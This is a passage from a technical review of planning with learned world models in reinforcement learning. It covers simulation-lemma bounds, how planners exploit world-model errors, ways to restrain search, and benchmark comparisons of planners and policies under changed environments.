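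$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDR}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mathrm{dec}(\hat{z}_{t+k}) - u_{t+k} \rVert^2$$

The gradient reaches the encoder and predictor as well as the decoder. This loss does not depend on a planner or policy, so RDR does not train the model and planner jointly.

For each training method, ten models together guided a CEM planner that sampled 128 action sequences per step. The table shows how much return the planner lost when it reset the memory, over two sets of 20 episodes per task.

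| Task | Return lost, standard training | Return lost, RDR |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, first set | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Pendulum, second set | 18.1 | 3.6 |
| Cartpole, first set | 17.1 | 12.8 |
| Cartpole, second set | 12.7 | 10.6 |

With standard training, the loss was 5% to 11% of the size of the return the planner achieved when it kept the memory. RDR removed about 80% of the loss on the pendulum, but only 25% and 16% on the cartpole. When the planner kept the memory, the two training methods were within 1.3 points of each other in every row, so RDR gave no clear advantage once the mismatch was gone.

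With matching rollouts, planning with either set of models gave about the same return as planning with the true dynamics, so the models were good enough for these tasks and the losses in the table come from how the planner used them. Shah and Shrestha call the control results preliminary, and the environment never changed, so the experiment does not show that RDR would help after a change in colour or friction. It does give a reason to check the planner's code before attributing a loss to a changed environment.

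A separate test measured drift in forecasts of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic system in which small errors grow quickly. The normalized error reached 0.5 after 39 steps with the standard model and after 70 with RDR. At step 39, the standard model's predicted latent state was 39% as far from the correct one as two unrelated states are from each other. RDR's was 33% as far, and its decoder was also more accurate than the standard model's at the same distance. Training on free-running rollouts therefore reduced the drift somewhat and made the decoder more tolerant of the drift that remained.

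### The simulation lemma

So far, we have measured error as a distance between states. A standard result called the simulation lemma relates this error to the reward the agent loses. It compares a policy's value in the real environment, $V$, with its value in the model, $\hat{V}$.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the model has the right reward function. Let $e$ be the largest total-variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The lemma states that for every policy and every starting state,

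$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \le \frac{\gamma e R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof follows one step of the policy. The reward at the current state is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves the difference in what comes next:

$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\big] + \gamma \Big( \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\hat{V}(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{M}}\big[\hat{V}(s')\big] \Big)$$

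Here $M$ is the environment and $\hat{M}$ the model. Let $\Delta$ be the largest value error at any state. The first term is at most $\gamma \Delta$. In the second, the two distributions differ in a share $e$ of their probability, and values lie between 0 and $R/(1-\gamma)$, so the term is at most $\gamma e R/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

$$\Delta \le \gamma \Delta + \frac{\gamma e R}{1-\gamma}$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

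With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, the highest possible value is 100. A model with $e = 0.01$ predicts 99% of the probability correctly at each step, but the bound on its value error is 99, which rules out almost nothing. With $e = 0.001$, the bound is 9.9. The bound is so large because its denominator is squared, which makes it grow quadratically with the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some methods keep their rollouts to fewer than ten steps.

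Part of the problem is the proof, which charges the full error $e$ again at every step, even after the two futures have largely separated. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much probability the two futures still share, which is at least $(1-e)^t$ after $t$ steps. Their bound is

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

This gives 49.7 for $e = 0.01$ and 9.0 for $e = 0.001$. No tighter bound can be derived from $e$ alone. Lobel and Parr show this with a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step in the environment, while the model predicts a chance $e$ per step of entering a state that gives no reward. A one-step error of 1% can therefore make the predicted value wrong by about half.

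The lemma is hard to apply to a particular planner because the error $e$ is a maximum over all states and actions. Researchers can rarely measure this maximum, and training controls only the average error on recorded data. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that replaces the maximum with an average over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. This average can still be large for a planner that tries unusual actions, even if the training loss was small.

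Total variation is also a coarse measure for deterministic models such as LeWorldModel. If the model predicts a single next state and the true one differs slightly, the two distributions share no probability, and $e = 1$ however close the states are. In the worked example above, the lemma gives no useful guarantee even after one step, when the prediction is off by only 5%. The Lipschitz bound suits such models better because it uses the distance between the states.

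### A bound for latent planners

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, derive a bound for models that predict latent states and plan toward a goal image. JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is the family that includes LeWorldModel. Their measure of loss is regret: how much less likely the chosen action sequence is to reach the goal than the best possible sequence. For a plan of $T$ steps in a deterministic environment, they show that

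$$\text{expected regret} \le 2\,T\,c\,\sqrt{\max_a \mathcal{R}(a)}$$

where $\mathcal{R}(a)$ measures the model's pretraining error for action $a$ and $c$ depends on the data. The bound grows linearly with the length of the plan, rather than exponentially, because it concerns the probability of missing the goal and not the distance by which the agent misses it. The square root makes progress slow: halving the bound takes a fourfold reduction in pretraining error.

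The theory assumes that the test environment is the training environment, but the constant $c$ in its bound indicates how the guarantee can fail when they differ. This constant is the largest value of $\sqrt{w(x_g \mid a)/w(x_0)}$ over actions, where $w(x_0)$ is the frequency of a starting state in the data and $w(x_g \mid a)$ is the frequency with which the goal state follows action $a$. As a starting state becomes rarer in the data, $c$ grows without limit, so the bound gives no guarantee for a scene that never occurred in training. Because $c$ is a maximum over actions, one badly modelled action is enough to make the bound large.

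On unmodified Push-T, Cui and colleagues found that DINO-WM's success rate fell from 64.0% at a horizon of 25 to 24.7% at 50 and 6.7% at 75. This fits the idea that longer plans accumulate more error, though longer tasks would probably be harder even with a perfect model.

### The same change for a planner and a fixed policy

The simulation lemma extends easily to a changed environment. Let $d$ be the largest total-variation distance between the old and new transition distributions. By the triangle inequality, the model's distance from the new environment is at most its distance from the old one plus the distance between the two environments, so $e$ becomes $e + d$:

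$$|V_{\mathrm{new}}(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \le \frac{\gamma (e + d) R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $d = 0.001$, the bound doubles from 9.9 to 19.8. With $d = 0.01$, the bound is 108.9, more than the highest possible value.

To find out how much reward the planner loses, suppose that its search finds the best policy for the model. Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in one environment and runs in another loses at most twice the value error. The model may underrate the truly best policy by that amount and overrate the chosen one by the same amount. The planner's loss in the new environment, compared with the best policy there, is therefore at most

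$$\frac{2\gamma (e + d) R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The same argument applies to a fixed policy that was optimal in the old environment. Its actions fit the old transitions in the way that the planner's actions fit the model, so its loss after the change is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma d R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The change adds the same amount to the planner's bound and the policy's bound. The planner's bound is larger because it also includes the term in $e$, which was there before the change. In the example with $e = d = 0.001$, the change adds 19.8 to each bound, for a total of 39.6 for the planner and 19.8 for the policy. A real policy is rarely optimal even in its training environment, and that shortfall would be added to its bound just as the model's error is added to the planner's.

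The comparison covers only changes in dynamics. A new colour doesn't change the transitions, so $d = 0$. The harm comes through the encoder, which a planner and an image-based policy both need.

The lemma alone therefore does not imply that a changed environment will reduce a planner's performance more than a policy's. But these are worst-case limits, and one agent can come much closer to the same limit than another. A planner may come closer than a policy because its search favours plans whose value the model overestimates.

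## How the planner's search selects the model's errors

Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses actions that score well only because the world model is wrong about them. This can happen even if the model isn't optimistic on average. When a planner compares many plans whose scores contain random errors, the plan with the highest score probably has an error in its favour. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why planners with visual world models fail.

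### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a planner considers one familiar plan, close to the training data, and 100 unfamiliar plans. The familiar plan is worth 1, and the model scores it correctly. The unfamiliar plans are all worth 0, but the model scores each of them with an independent Gaussian error of mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. The largest of 100 draws from a standard Gaussian is 2.51 on average, so the highest-scoring unfamiliar plan scores about 2.51 × 0.3 = 0.75 on average. That is less than 1, so the planner usually chooses the familiar plan.

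Now suppose a change in the environment doubles the standard deviation of the errors. The best unfamiliar plan then appears to be worth about 1.5, so the planner almost always chooses it and gets nothing.

| Unfamiliar plans | Standard deviation of the error | Average score of the best one | Chance of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.50 | 99% |
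| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 35% |

Raising the error by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, makes the planner choose badly almost half of the time. With 1,000 candidates and an error of 0.3, the best unfamiliar plan scores just below 1 on average, but its score varies enough that the planner chooses it about a third of the time.

For $N$ independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score exceeds the true value by about

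$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

This approximation is somewhat too high for small $N$, but it shows that the excess is proportional to the error and grows very slowly with the number of candidates. At the original error, the planner would have to score about two million unfamiliar plans before the best one appeared to be worth 1.5. A modest change in the environment can therefore do more harm than a large increase in search.

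The example assumes that the errors are independent. Real errors are correlated, because two plans that push the block in nearly the same way rely on nearly the same predictions. As Jia and colleagues point out, an error shared by all candidates doesn't change the choice. If a new background raised every score by 0.5, the planner would still choose the familiar plan.

Errors that only the unfamiliar plans share are more harmful. If the errors of any two such plans have correlation $\rho$, the average score of the highest-scoring one is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and $\rho = 0.75$, it falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The planner still chooses badly about a third of the time, because the shared part of the error sometimes raises the scores of all 100 plans at once.

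CEM's 9,000 candidates in the Push-T setting are correlated, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. But CEM refits its distribution around the elites, so if the same error gives several elites their low cost, the next samples cluster around that error. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this concentration and notes that the latent distance to the goal does not keep the search near the actions or rollouts in the training data.

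### Missed plans and misranked plans

A plan may fail because the planner exploited the model's errors or because the search never tried a good plan. To separate the two, Jia and colleagues take goals from recorded trajectories, so that they know a sequence of actions that works, and score that sequence with the planner's cost function. If it scores better than every candidate that CEM tried, the search missed it. If some candidate scores as well or better, the model has ranked that candidate at least as high as a plan that works.

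On unmodified Push-T, the search caused most of the failures. CEM missed a working plan with a lower objective value than the one it chose in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and in 23 of 28 failures with a second model, JEPA-WM.

The results were the opposite on short tasks from Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In all 67 of DINO-WM's failures, CEM had tried a candidate whose predicted cost was no higher than the known solution's. The model predicted a cost of 0.58 for the known solutions, although their true cost was 0, and 0.32 for CEM's choices. When the researchers executed CEM's lowest-cost candidates, every one that failed had a higher true cost than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3.

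The cost function worked well on images of the real outcomes, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but its AUROC fell to 0.54 on the model's predictions. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Jia and colleagues also stored the predictor's numbers at lower precision, which increased the model's error while keeping the task and planner the same. On 32 Push-T tasks, the share of DINO-WM's failures in which the model misranked the plans rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. JEPA-WM tolerated 5 bits but reached 73% at 4 bits. The experiment has the same structure as the worked example, although lower precision is not an environment change. As the error grows, a planner that had failed mainly because it searched too little starts to choose overrated plans.

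### Gradients find errors directly

CEM has to come across an overrated plan by sampling. A gradient-based planner can compute the way to one. Write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost plus an error, $\hat{c}(a) = c(a) + \epsilon(a)$. The planner moves against the gradient

$$\nabla \hat{c}(a) = \nabla c(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a)$$

and cannot tell the two terms apart. It therefore lowers the true cost where the first term dominates and makes the error more favourable where the second does.

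Adversarial examples in image classification arise in the same way. An attacker computes how each pixel affects the classifier's output and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The effects of these shifts add up to a large change in the output.

A Push-T plan of 25 environment steps has 50 numbers, two per step. Suppose that changing any one of them by a small amount $\eta$ changes the error by $m\eta$, up or down. Random changes of this size to all 50 numbers mostly cancel, typically moving the error by $\sqrt{50}\,m\eta$, about $7m\eta$. Following the gradient moves it by $50m\eta$. A random candidate would match all 50 of the gradient's signs about once in $10^{15}$ draws.

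Gradient-based planners also fail without exploiting the model's errors, as when they get stuck in a flat region of the predicted cost. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* identifies flat regions and poor local minima as causes of failure, along with the unfamiliar states that the search reaches, and retrains the model on planned trajectories in response.

### Agents that do not search at deployment

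A policy that acts without search may choose badly in a changed environment, but it doesn't compare thousands of actions and pick the one whose outcome the model overestimates most.

Training a policy in imagination is a form of search, although the policy does not search at deployment either. The training algorithm adjusts the policy toward behaviour with a high predicted return, so the policy may learn behaviour that works only in the world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the term "model exploitation" partly to researchers who described such policies as exploiting regions where the model had little data.

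When the environment changes, a planner can exploit the errors that the change creates in the model, because it searches again at every decision. A policy trained with the model has learned to exploit only the errors that the model had during training, and a designer can detect many of these by testing the policy in the original environment.

### Why almost any imperfect model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a formal definition. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\hat{M}}(\pi)$ its return in the model, with the same rewards. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies with

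$$J_M(\pi) > J_M(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\hat{M}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{M}}(\pi)$$

An agent that trusts the model would then prefer the worse policy. Alver and Precup's condition for a performance-resembling model excludes exactly such reversals.

The paper proves that any set containing a policy and all policies close enough to it has a reversal, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or, trivially, all policies have the same value. The direction of small change that raises a policy's return fastest can differ between the environment and the model. If it does, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the two directions agree at every policy, the model ranks all policies correctly. The result holds even among near-optimal policies, so excluding bad ones doesn't prevent reversals.

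The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but the reversal may be tiny and a planner may never find it. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions. It does not cover a planner that compares a finite list of plans, although the paper found no general guarantee of safety for such lists either.

A second result concerns reversals large enough to matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $e$ be the model's largest one-step error, as in the simulation lemma. No reversal exceeds $\varepsilon$ on both sides as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

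$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/e}}{2}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. If a change in the environment raises $e$ to 0.04, the safe horizon shrinks to 6 steps. The paper also gives a simpler rule, which requires a horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/e}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, ruling out reversals larger than 1 requires an $e$ of about 0.0001, which is far more accuracy than one can expect after a change in friction or mass.

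### Experiments with more and less search

If planners exploit their models, more search should sometimes lower the predicted cost but make the outcome worse. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, tested this on Push-T with a small network that repeatedly updates a plan using the gradient of the predicted cost. Chen used eight scenes and two related predictors, for 16 cases. In each case, the agent executed the same first ten commands. Chen then varied the number of updates for the next planning decision and used eight updates for all later ones.

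With 4, 8 and 12 updates, the agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of the 16 cases. The extra updates turned two successes into failures, one with each predictor, and no failures into successes. In those two cases the plan's cost fell, from 19.7 to 10.3 and from 21.7 to 7.5, as we would expect if the planner was exploiting the model's errors.

However, both changes occurred in a single scene, and the predictors are related, so they are not two independent tests. If extra updates had no effect on average, the one scene that changed would have been as likely to get worse as to get better, so the result is about as informative as one coin toss. Chen adds that errors in the predictor are only one possible cause, along with how the latent distance measures success and the decisions that followed.

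Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a larger sample in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, they chose a reduced search budget on one set of episodes and tested it on 100 others. The reduced budget averaged 30% of the full one. The success rate was at most 2 percentage points below that of the full search in 14 combinations, and 6 points below in the worst case.

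Most of the increases were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception is INTACT, a model with a learned policy for proposing actions. On a task where an arm must reach a target, INTACT's success rate rose from 85% with the full search to 100% with 3.3% of that search. A short search stays closer to the policy's proposals, so a plausible explanation is that the full search exploited the model's errors more, though Li and colleagues did not test for this.

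Whether more search helps seems to depend on how good the model's predictions are. Jia and colleagues ran CEM with four times as many candidates. On Push-T, where the usual problem was that the search missed a good plan, successes rose from 62 to 70 of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but DINO-WM's successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's rose from 27 to 34, which could be due to chance.

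None of these experiments changed the environment between training and test. They support the mechanism, but they do not measure how much of the drop in performance after a change comes from the planner exploiting the model's errors.

### Scoring a step that the agent never executes

A planner can also choose badly because it scores the predicted state at the wrong step. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, presented at ICML 2026) examines planning with models like LeWorldModel when the planner optimizes a plan of $H$ steps but the agent executes only the first $K$ before replanning. The usual cost is the distance between the goal and the predicted state at step $H$, but the agent replans before reaching that step.

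Suppose a planner looks five steps ahead ($H = 5$) and executes one ($K = 1$). A plan that wastes its first step and makes up for it later can score as well as one that makes progress immediately. After executing the first step, the planner plans again and may choose another plan that delays its progress. Prediction errors also accumulate over the steps, so they affect the choice of plan more when the planner scores step $H$ than they would if it scored step $K$.

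Vesessook and Yang scored the predicted state at step $K$ instead, which repaired planning on Push-T and on the navigation task TwoRoom. Summing the distance at every step substantially repaired planning on a broader set of standard tasks. The models had therefore been usable, and the failures attributed to them in the original tests came from the planner's setup.

Changing the scoring step was not enough on a deceptive version of TwoRoom with a far door, where the best single latent cost reached 26.5% success. Setting intermediate waypoints and reaching them with a local controller gave 78.8% to 92.7%, although retrieving the nearest recorded example also did well. Similarly, a low score after an environment change can come from a cost that favors bad plans in the new layout, even if the model's predictions are accurate.

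### Restraints on the search

The simplest way to restrain the search is to consider fewer plans. In the worked example with the doubled error, the best of ten unfamiliar plans appears to be worth 0.92, and the planner usually chooses well again. But a smaller search misses more good plans, and missing good plans was already the main problem on unmodified Push-T.

Designers can instead keep the candidates close to the training data, as MuZero does when its learned policy guides the tree search. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, did this for a robot policy that they could query but not modify. When a learned monitor detects that the policy's progress has stalled, CEM searches a world model for a short correction. The search starts from the policy's own action and varies it along only 13 of the 60 possible directions, which together account for 98% of the variation in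 recorded action sequences.

Over 3,000 paired trials on ten simulated tasks, this raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. On a subset of four tasks, replacing the data-based variation with generic smooth noise lowered the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. Crosby and colleagues also ran eight tests in which they increased one kind of variation in the starting positions by half, or introduced it for the first time, without retraining the model. The planner helped in seven of them.

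The restraint reduced exploitation but did not end it. The corrections saved 369 trials that the policy would have failed, but caused failures in 102 that it would have completed. On one task, the model predicted that the robot would grasp a thin wine bottle, but the robot sometimes knocked it over. Confining the search to familiar actions also prevents it from finding solutions that require unfamiliar ones. The main result is not zero-shot, because the method needs 200 rollouts of the policy per task, labelled as successes or failures and collected under the same variation as in the main test. In a separate test on a real robot, each planning cycle took 108 milliseconds.

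Results from Jia and colleagues show when such a restraint helps. On Metaworld, starting CEM from recorded action sequences raised DINO-WM's successes from 45 to 88 of 112. On a further 168 tasks, averaging the 30 nearest recorded sequences, without using the model, solved 127, while using the model to choose among the same 30 solved at most 87. On Push-T, where the model's rankings were better, averaging solved only 44 of 96 tasks, compared with about 80 for the CEM search that started from recordings. Averaging also needs dense recordings and the goal position of the robot's hand.

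An uncertainty penalty lets the planner consider unfamiliar plans but lowers their scores. A common version trains several models and penalizes plans on which their predictions disagree. In the worked example, subtracting one standard deviation of the doubled error lowers the best unfamiliar score from 1.5 to 0.9, so the familiar plan wins. But if the models' estimated uncertainty stays at 0.3 after the change, the score is 1.2 and the planner chooses the wrong plan. Even when the penalty works, it can make the planner reject an unfamiliar plan that is better.

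Disagreement can be a poor predictor of danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles it could only partly observe. As the weight of the penalty on disagreement rose from 0 to 5, collisions rose from 26% to 34% of 200 episodes. The difference is less than two standard errors if the episodes are treated as independent, so the safer conclusion is that the penalty did not help. Disagreement was high where the robot's future was hard to predict, which had little to do with where the obstacles were. Penalizing predicted closeness to obstacles instead cut collisions to 1%. Wang limits the finding to partly observable settings with abrupt costs. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* similarly reports that disagreement identified obstacles in a driving task about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

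A shorter horizon limits the accumulated error but can put the goal out of reach. In Metaworld's usual protocol, the goal is 100 steps away and the planner's horizon is six planning steps. Jia and colleagues found that no plan could reach the goal within that horizon. In all 44 failures, an expert's opening actions scored no better on the planner's objective than the candidates CEM had considered.

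Frequent replanning takes more computation and gives the planner more chances to select an error. When Crosby and colleagues executed two planned actions at a time instead of five, success fell by 1.3 points, which is within sampling error. In a small check of two scenes with LeWorldModel, Chen found that CEM solved both when it replanned every 25 commands and neither when it replanned every five, even though the more frequent version scored ten times as many candidates. That version also received a longer history of images, so we can't tell from these scenes which difference mattered.

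## Planners and model-free policies under the same changes

Direct comparisons do not show that either planners or model-free policies consistently lose more performance when the environment changes, although model exploitation is a reason to expect planners to lose more. On new game levels, a planning agent outscored a closely matched model-free one, but much of its advantage came from learning a model and only part from using it to choose actions. When the dynamics change, which type of agent does better depends on the task. For changes in appearance, the agents in the main comparison differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of planning.

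### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The planner and the policy should learn from the same data. Otherwise, an agent that saw more colours or layouts in training has an advantage unrelated to planning. The two should also share an encoder, since pretrained visual features alone may make an agent more tolerant of recolouring.

Less obvious differences in the inputs also matter. An agent can infer an object's speed from three frames but not from one. Many planners also receive the true reward function, which a policy usually has to learn about from experience.

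Both agents must then face the same change, and each agent's loss has to start from its own score in the unmodified environment. If $s_0$ is that score and $s_1$ is the score after the change, one can report the loss in points or the share that the agent keeps:

$$s_0 - s_1 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{s_1}{s_0}$$

The two measures can rank two agents differently. A planner that falls from 90% to 60% loses 30 points and keeps 67% of its score, while a policy that falls from 40% to 20% loses 20 points and keeps 50%. For someone choosing an agent, $s_1$ itself may matter more than either measure.

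The single-change Push-T tests had no model-free policy, and each of the studies below leaves at least one of these conditions unmet.

### Why reusing a model can help or hurt

For example, suppose an agent can move in four directions on a 10-by-10 grid, which a wall with one door divides into two rooms of 50 cells each. A complete world model has to cover 400 combinations of cell and action. A goal-conditioned policy has to choose good actions for 9,900 pairs of start and goal. A planner with a correct model can work out a route for any of these pairs, including pairs that never occurred in its data.

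Moving the door changes only four of the 400 transitions, two at the old opening and two at the new one. But in 5,000 of the 9,900 pairs, the start and goal are in different rooms, so all of those routes must now pass through the new door. If the model gets the wall positions from the image and has learned that walls block movement, it predicts correctly in the new layout, and the planner finds the new routes without further training.

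If the model has instead memorized where the door was, four wrong transitions make all 5,000 routes fail, and replanning with the same model returns the same blocked route. A policy that memorized the door's location does no better. The planner's advantage therefore depends on whether the model has learned a rule that holds in both layouts.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025), which introduced PLDM, argues for planning in a setting where reusing a learned model across tasks should matter. The agent has a fixed dataset of states and actions without rewards, and must use it to solve a variety of tasks in an environment whose layout may also vary. A policy for this setting has to take the task $z$ as an extra input, $\pi(s, z)$, and learn what to do for every task from data without task labels. A planner can learn the transitions first and use the task only to score its plans.

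The paper considers only deterministic dynamics, which favours planners because a model that predicts a single next state can be exactly right. In an environment with random transitions, the same model would be wrong at some steps even if the environment had not changed.

### Planners and policies trained on the same recordings

In the LeWorldModel experiments, Maes and colleagues compared three planners (LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM) with three goal-conditioned policies on four tasks: Push-T, OGBench-Cube, TwoRoom and Reacher, where a two-joint arm must reach a target configuration. One policy used behavioural cloning, and the other two, GCIVL and GCIQL, used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded behaviour but tries to improve on it.

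GCIVL and GCIQL first learn a value function $V(s, g)$, an estimate of how good state $s$ is for reaching goal $g$. They fit it with an asymmetric squared error,

$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)| \, u^2$$

where $u$ is the target minus the current estimate. With $\tau = 0.9$, for example, an estimate that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is equally far too high. The estimate therefore moves toward the better outcomes in the data. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that led to higher-valued states:

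$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(\beta A)\,\lVert \pi(s, g) - a \rVert^2\right]$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better the recorded action $a$ turned out than the value function predicted, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the advantage counts.

This loss pulls the policy only toward recorded actions. An unrecorded action with an overestimated value has no direct effect on the policy, whereas CEM would sample such an action and might choose it. But the same restriction limits how far the policy can depart from the recorded behaviour when a new situation requires different actions.

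The policies are most comparable to DINO-WM because they all use features from the same pretrained image encoder, DINOv2, whereas LeWorldModel and PLDM train their own encoders. The comparison is still imperfect. On Push-T and OGBench-Cube, for example, LeWorldModel's predictor receives three past frames, while the behavioural-cloning policy receives only the current observation and the goal.

The comparison also tested no changed environments. All starts and goals came from the recordings, so the results measure performance on familiar states. They can supply the baselines $s_0$ for comparing losses in score, but not the scores after a change. The ranking of the planners also depends on the task. LeWorldModel scores higher than DINO-WM on Push-T and Reacher but lower on TwoRoom and OGBench-Cube. A policy could therefore beat one planner and lose to another even if the environment stays the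 same.

### Changes in appearance

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison under changed conditions. It compares two families of models for robots that follow written instructions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network pretrained on images and text and usually maps the current observation and instruction directly to actions. A world action model (WAM) starts from a network pretrained to generate video, and it predicts the future as well as producing an action.

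WAMs do not normally choose actions by planning, in the sense used here. LingBot-VA predicts a future state and then generates the actions that fit it. Cosmos-Policy generates the future state and the actions together. Neither procedure compares the predicted outcomes of many candidate actions, so neither involves a search that could exploit the model's errors. Cosmos-Policy can also plan with its predicted states and values, but Zhang and colleagues discuss the WAMs they test as policies.

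The study used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with one robot arm, and its own benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which has two arms. Both apply the same seven kinds of change. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus compared with its score in the unmodified environment. MOTUS is a hybrid that has a video-generation network but produces its actions through a separate vision-language network.

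| Points lost after a change in | LingBot-VA (WAM) | MOTUS (hybrid) | π0.5 (VLA) | X-VLA (VLA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 63.2 | 65.4 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 55.9 | 2.0 | 50.8 | 0.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Lighting | 3.1 | 2.4 | 28.8 | 2.5 |
| Background | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Image noise | 11.2 | 43.9 | 13.5 | 15.9 |
| Added objects | 4.2 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 30.8 |
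| Average | 20.5 | 17.8 | 22.6 | 14.3 |
| *Unmodified score* | *92.1%* | *87.0%* | *78.4%* | *65.6%* |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that LingBot-VA has the highest overall score, 74.2%, which matches an average over eight conditions, including the unmodified one. LingBot-VA averages 71.6% over the seven changes alone, still the highest of the four, but its lead comes largely from its high starting point. X-VLA loses the fewest percentage points. LingBot-VA and X-VLA each keep 78% of their unmodified scores, while MOTUS keeps 80% and π0.5 keeps 71%.

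The kind of change matters more than these averages show. LingBot-VA's success rate barely changes with a new background and falls only a little with added objects, but moving the camera or changing the starting pose reduces it by more than half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining on video offers limited benefit when the geometry of the scene changes. The two VLAs also differ greatly. A new starting pose reduces π0.5's success rate by about two thirds but barely lowers X-VLA's.

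On LIBERO-Plus, the VLA π0.5 has the smallest overall loss, falling 11.2 points from 96.9% to 85.7%. The WAMs GE-Act and Cosmos-Policy come next, losing 14.1 and 16.3 points. The other VLAs and hybrids lose between 18 and 52 points.

Differences in training data could account for much of this. π0.5 learned from several kinds of robot data as well as images and text from the web, while Cosmos-Policy was trained on only 185 task-specific trajectories after its video pretraining. The implementation also affects scores. π0, an earlier VLA, scored 53.6% overall in the benchmark's original results but 69.4% when Zhang and colleagues ran a different implementation. That 16-point difference is larger than the difference in loss between π0.5 and either WAM.

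When Zhang and colleagues added noise to the input images, Cosmos-Policy's predicted images remained accurate and even removed the noise from the moving arm. Under some unusual backgrounds, however, the predicted images contained severe distortions and inconsistent colours. Zhang and colleagues expect such predictions to lead to inaccurate actions. The error would then pass from encoder to prediction to action, as in a planner, but without a search at the end. Prediction also takes time. The WAMs took at least 4.8 times as long per inference as π0.5, and LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds in its RoboTwin setting.

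The benchmarks therefore show that a model that generates a future can tolerate changes in lighting and background well, but not whether search increases or reduces the loss in performance. A direct test would be to train DINO-WM and a behavioural-cloning policy on the same Push-T recordings, with the same DINOv2 features and input frames, and then recolour the scene for both.

### New layouts

Most of the evidence on new layouts is older and comes from tests of MuZero in games. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and good actions rather than future images, and it uses the results of its tree search as training targets. It therefore combines planning with joint training, and its results may not carry over to planners like LeWorldModel.

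Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an unusually well-controlled comparison of MuZero with and without search at test time. MuZero's network outputs a policy that guides the search, and this policy can also act alone. The two agents therefore share the same data, encoder and other learned components, so the difference between their scores isolates what search contributes at test time. The policy is not model-free, however, because it learned from the results of searches.

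Planning contributed little in unchanged environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained several versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The versions differed in what they used search for. Scores were scaled so that a randomly initialized policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
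|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions at test time | 100% |

Search during training accounted for more than 40 points and search at test time for about 10. The benefit at test time came mostly from a few tasks, notably Go and the balancing task Acrobot.

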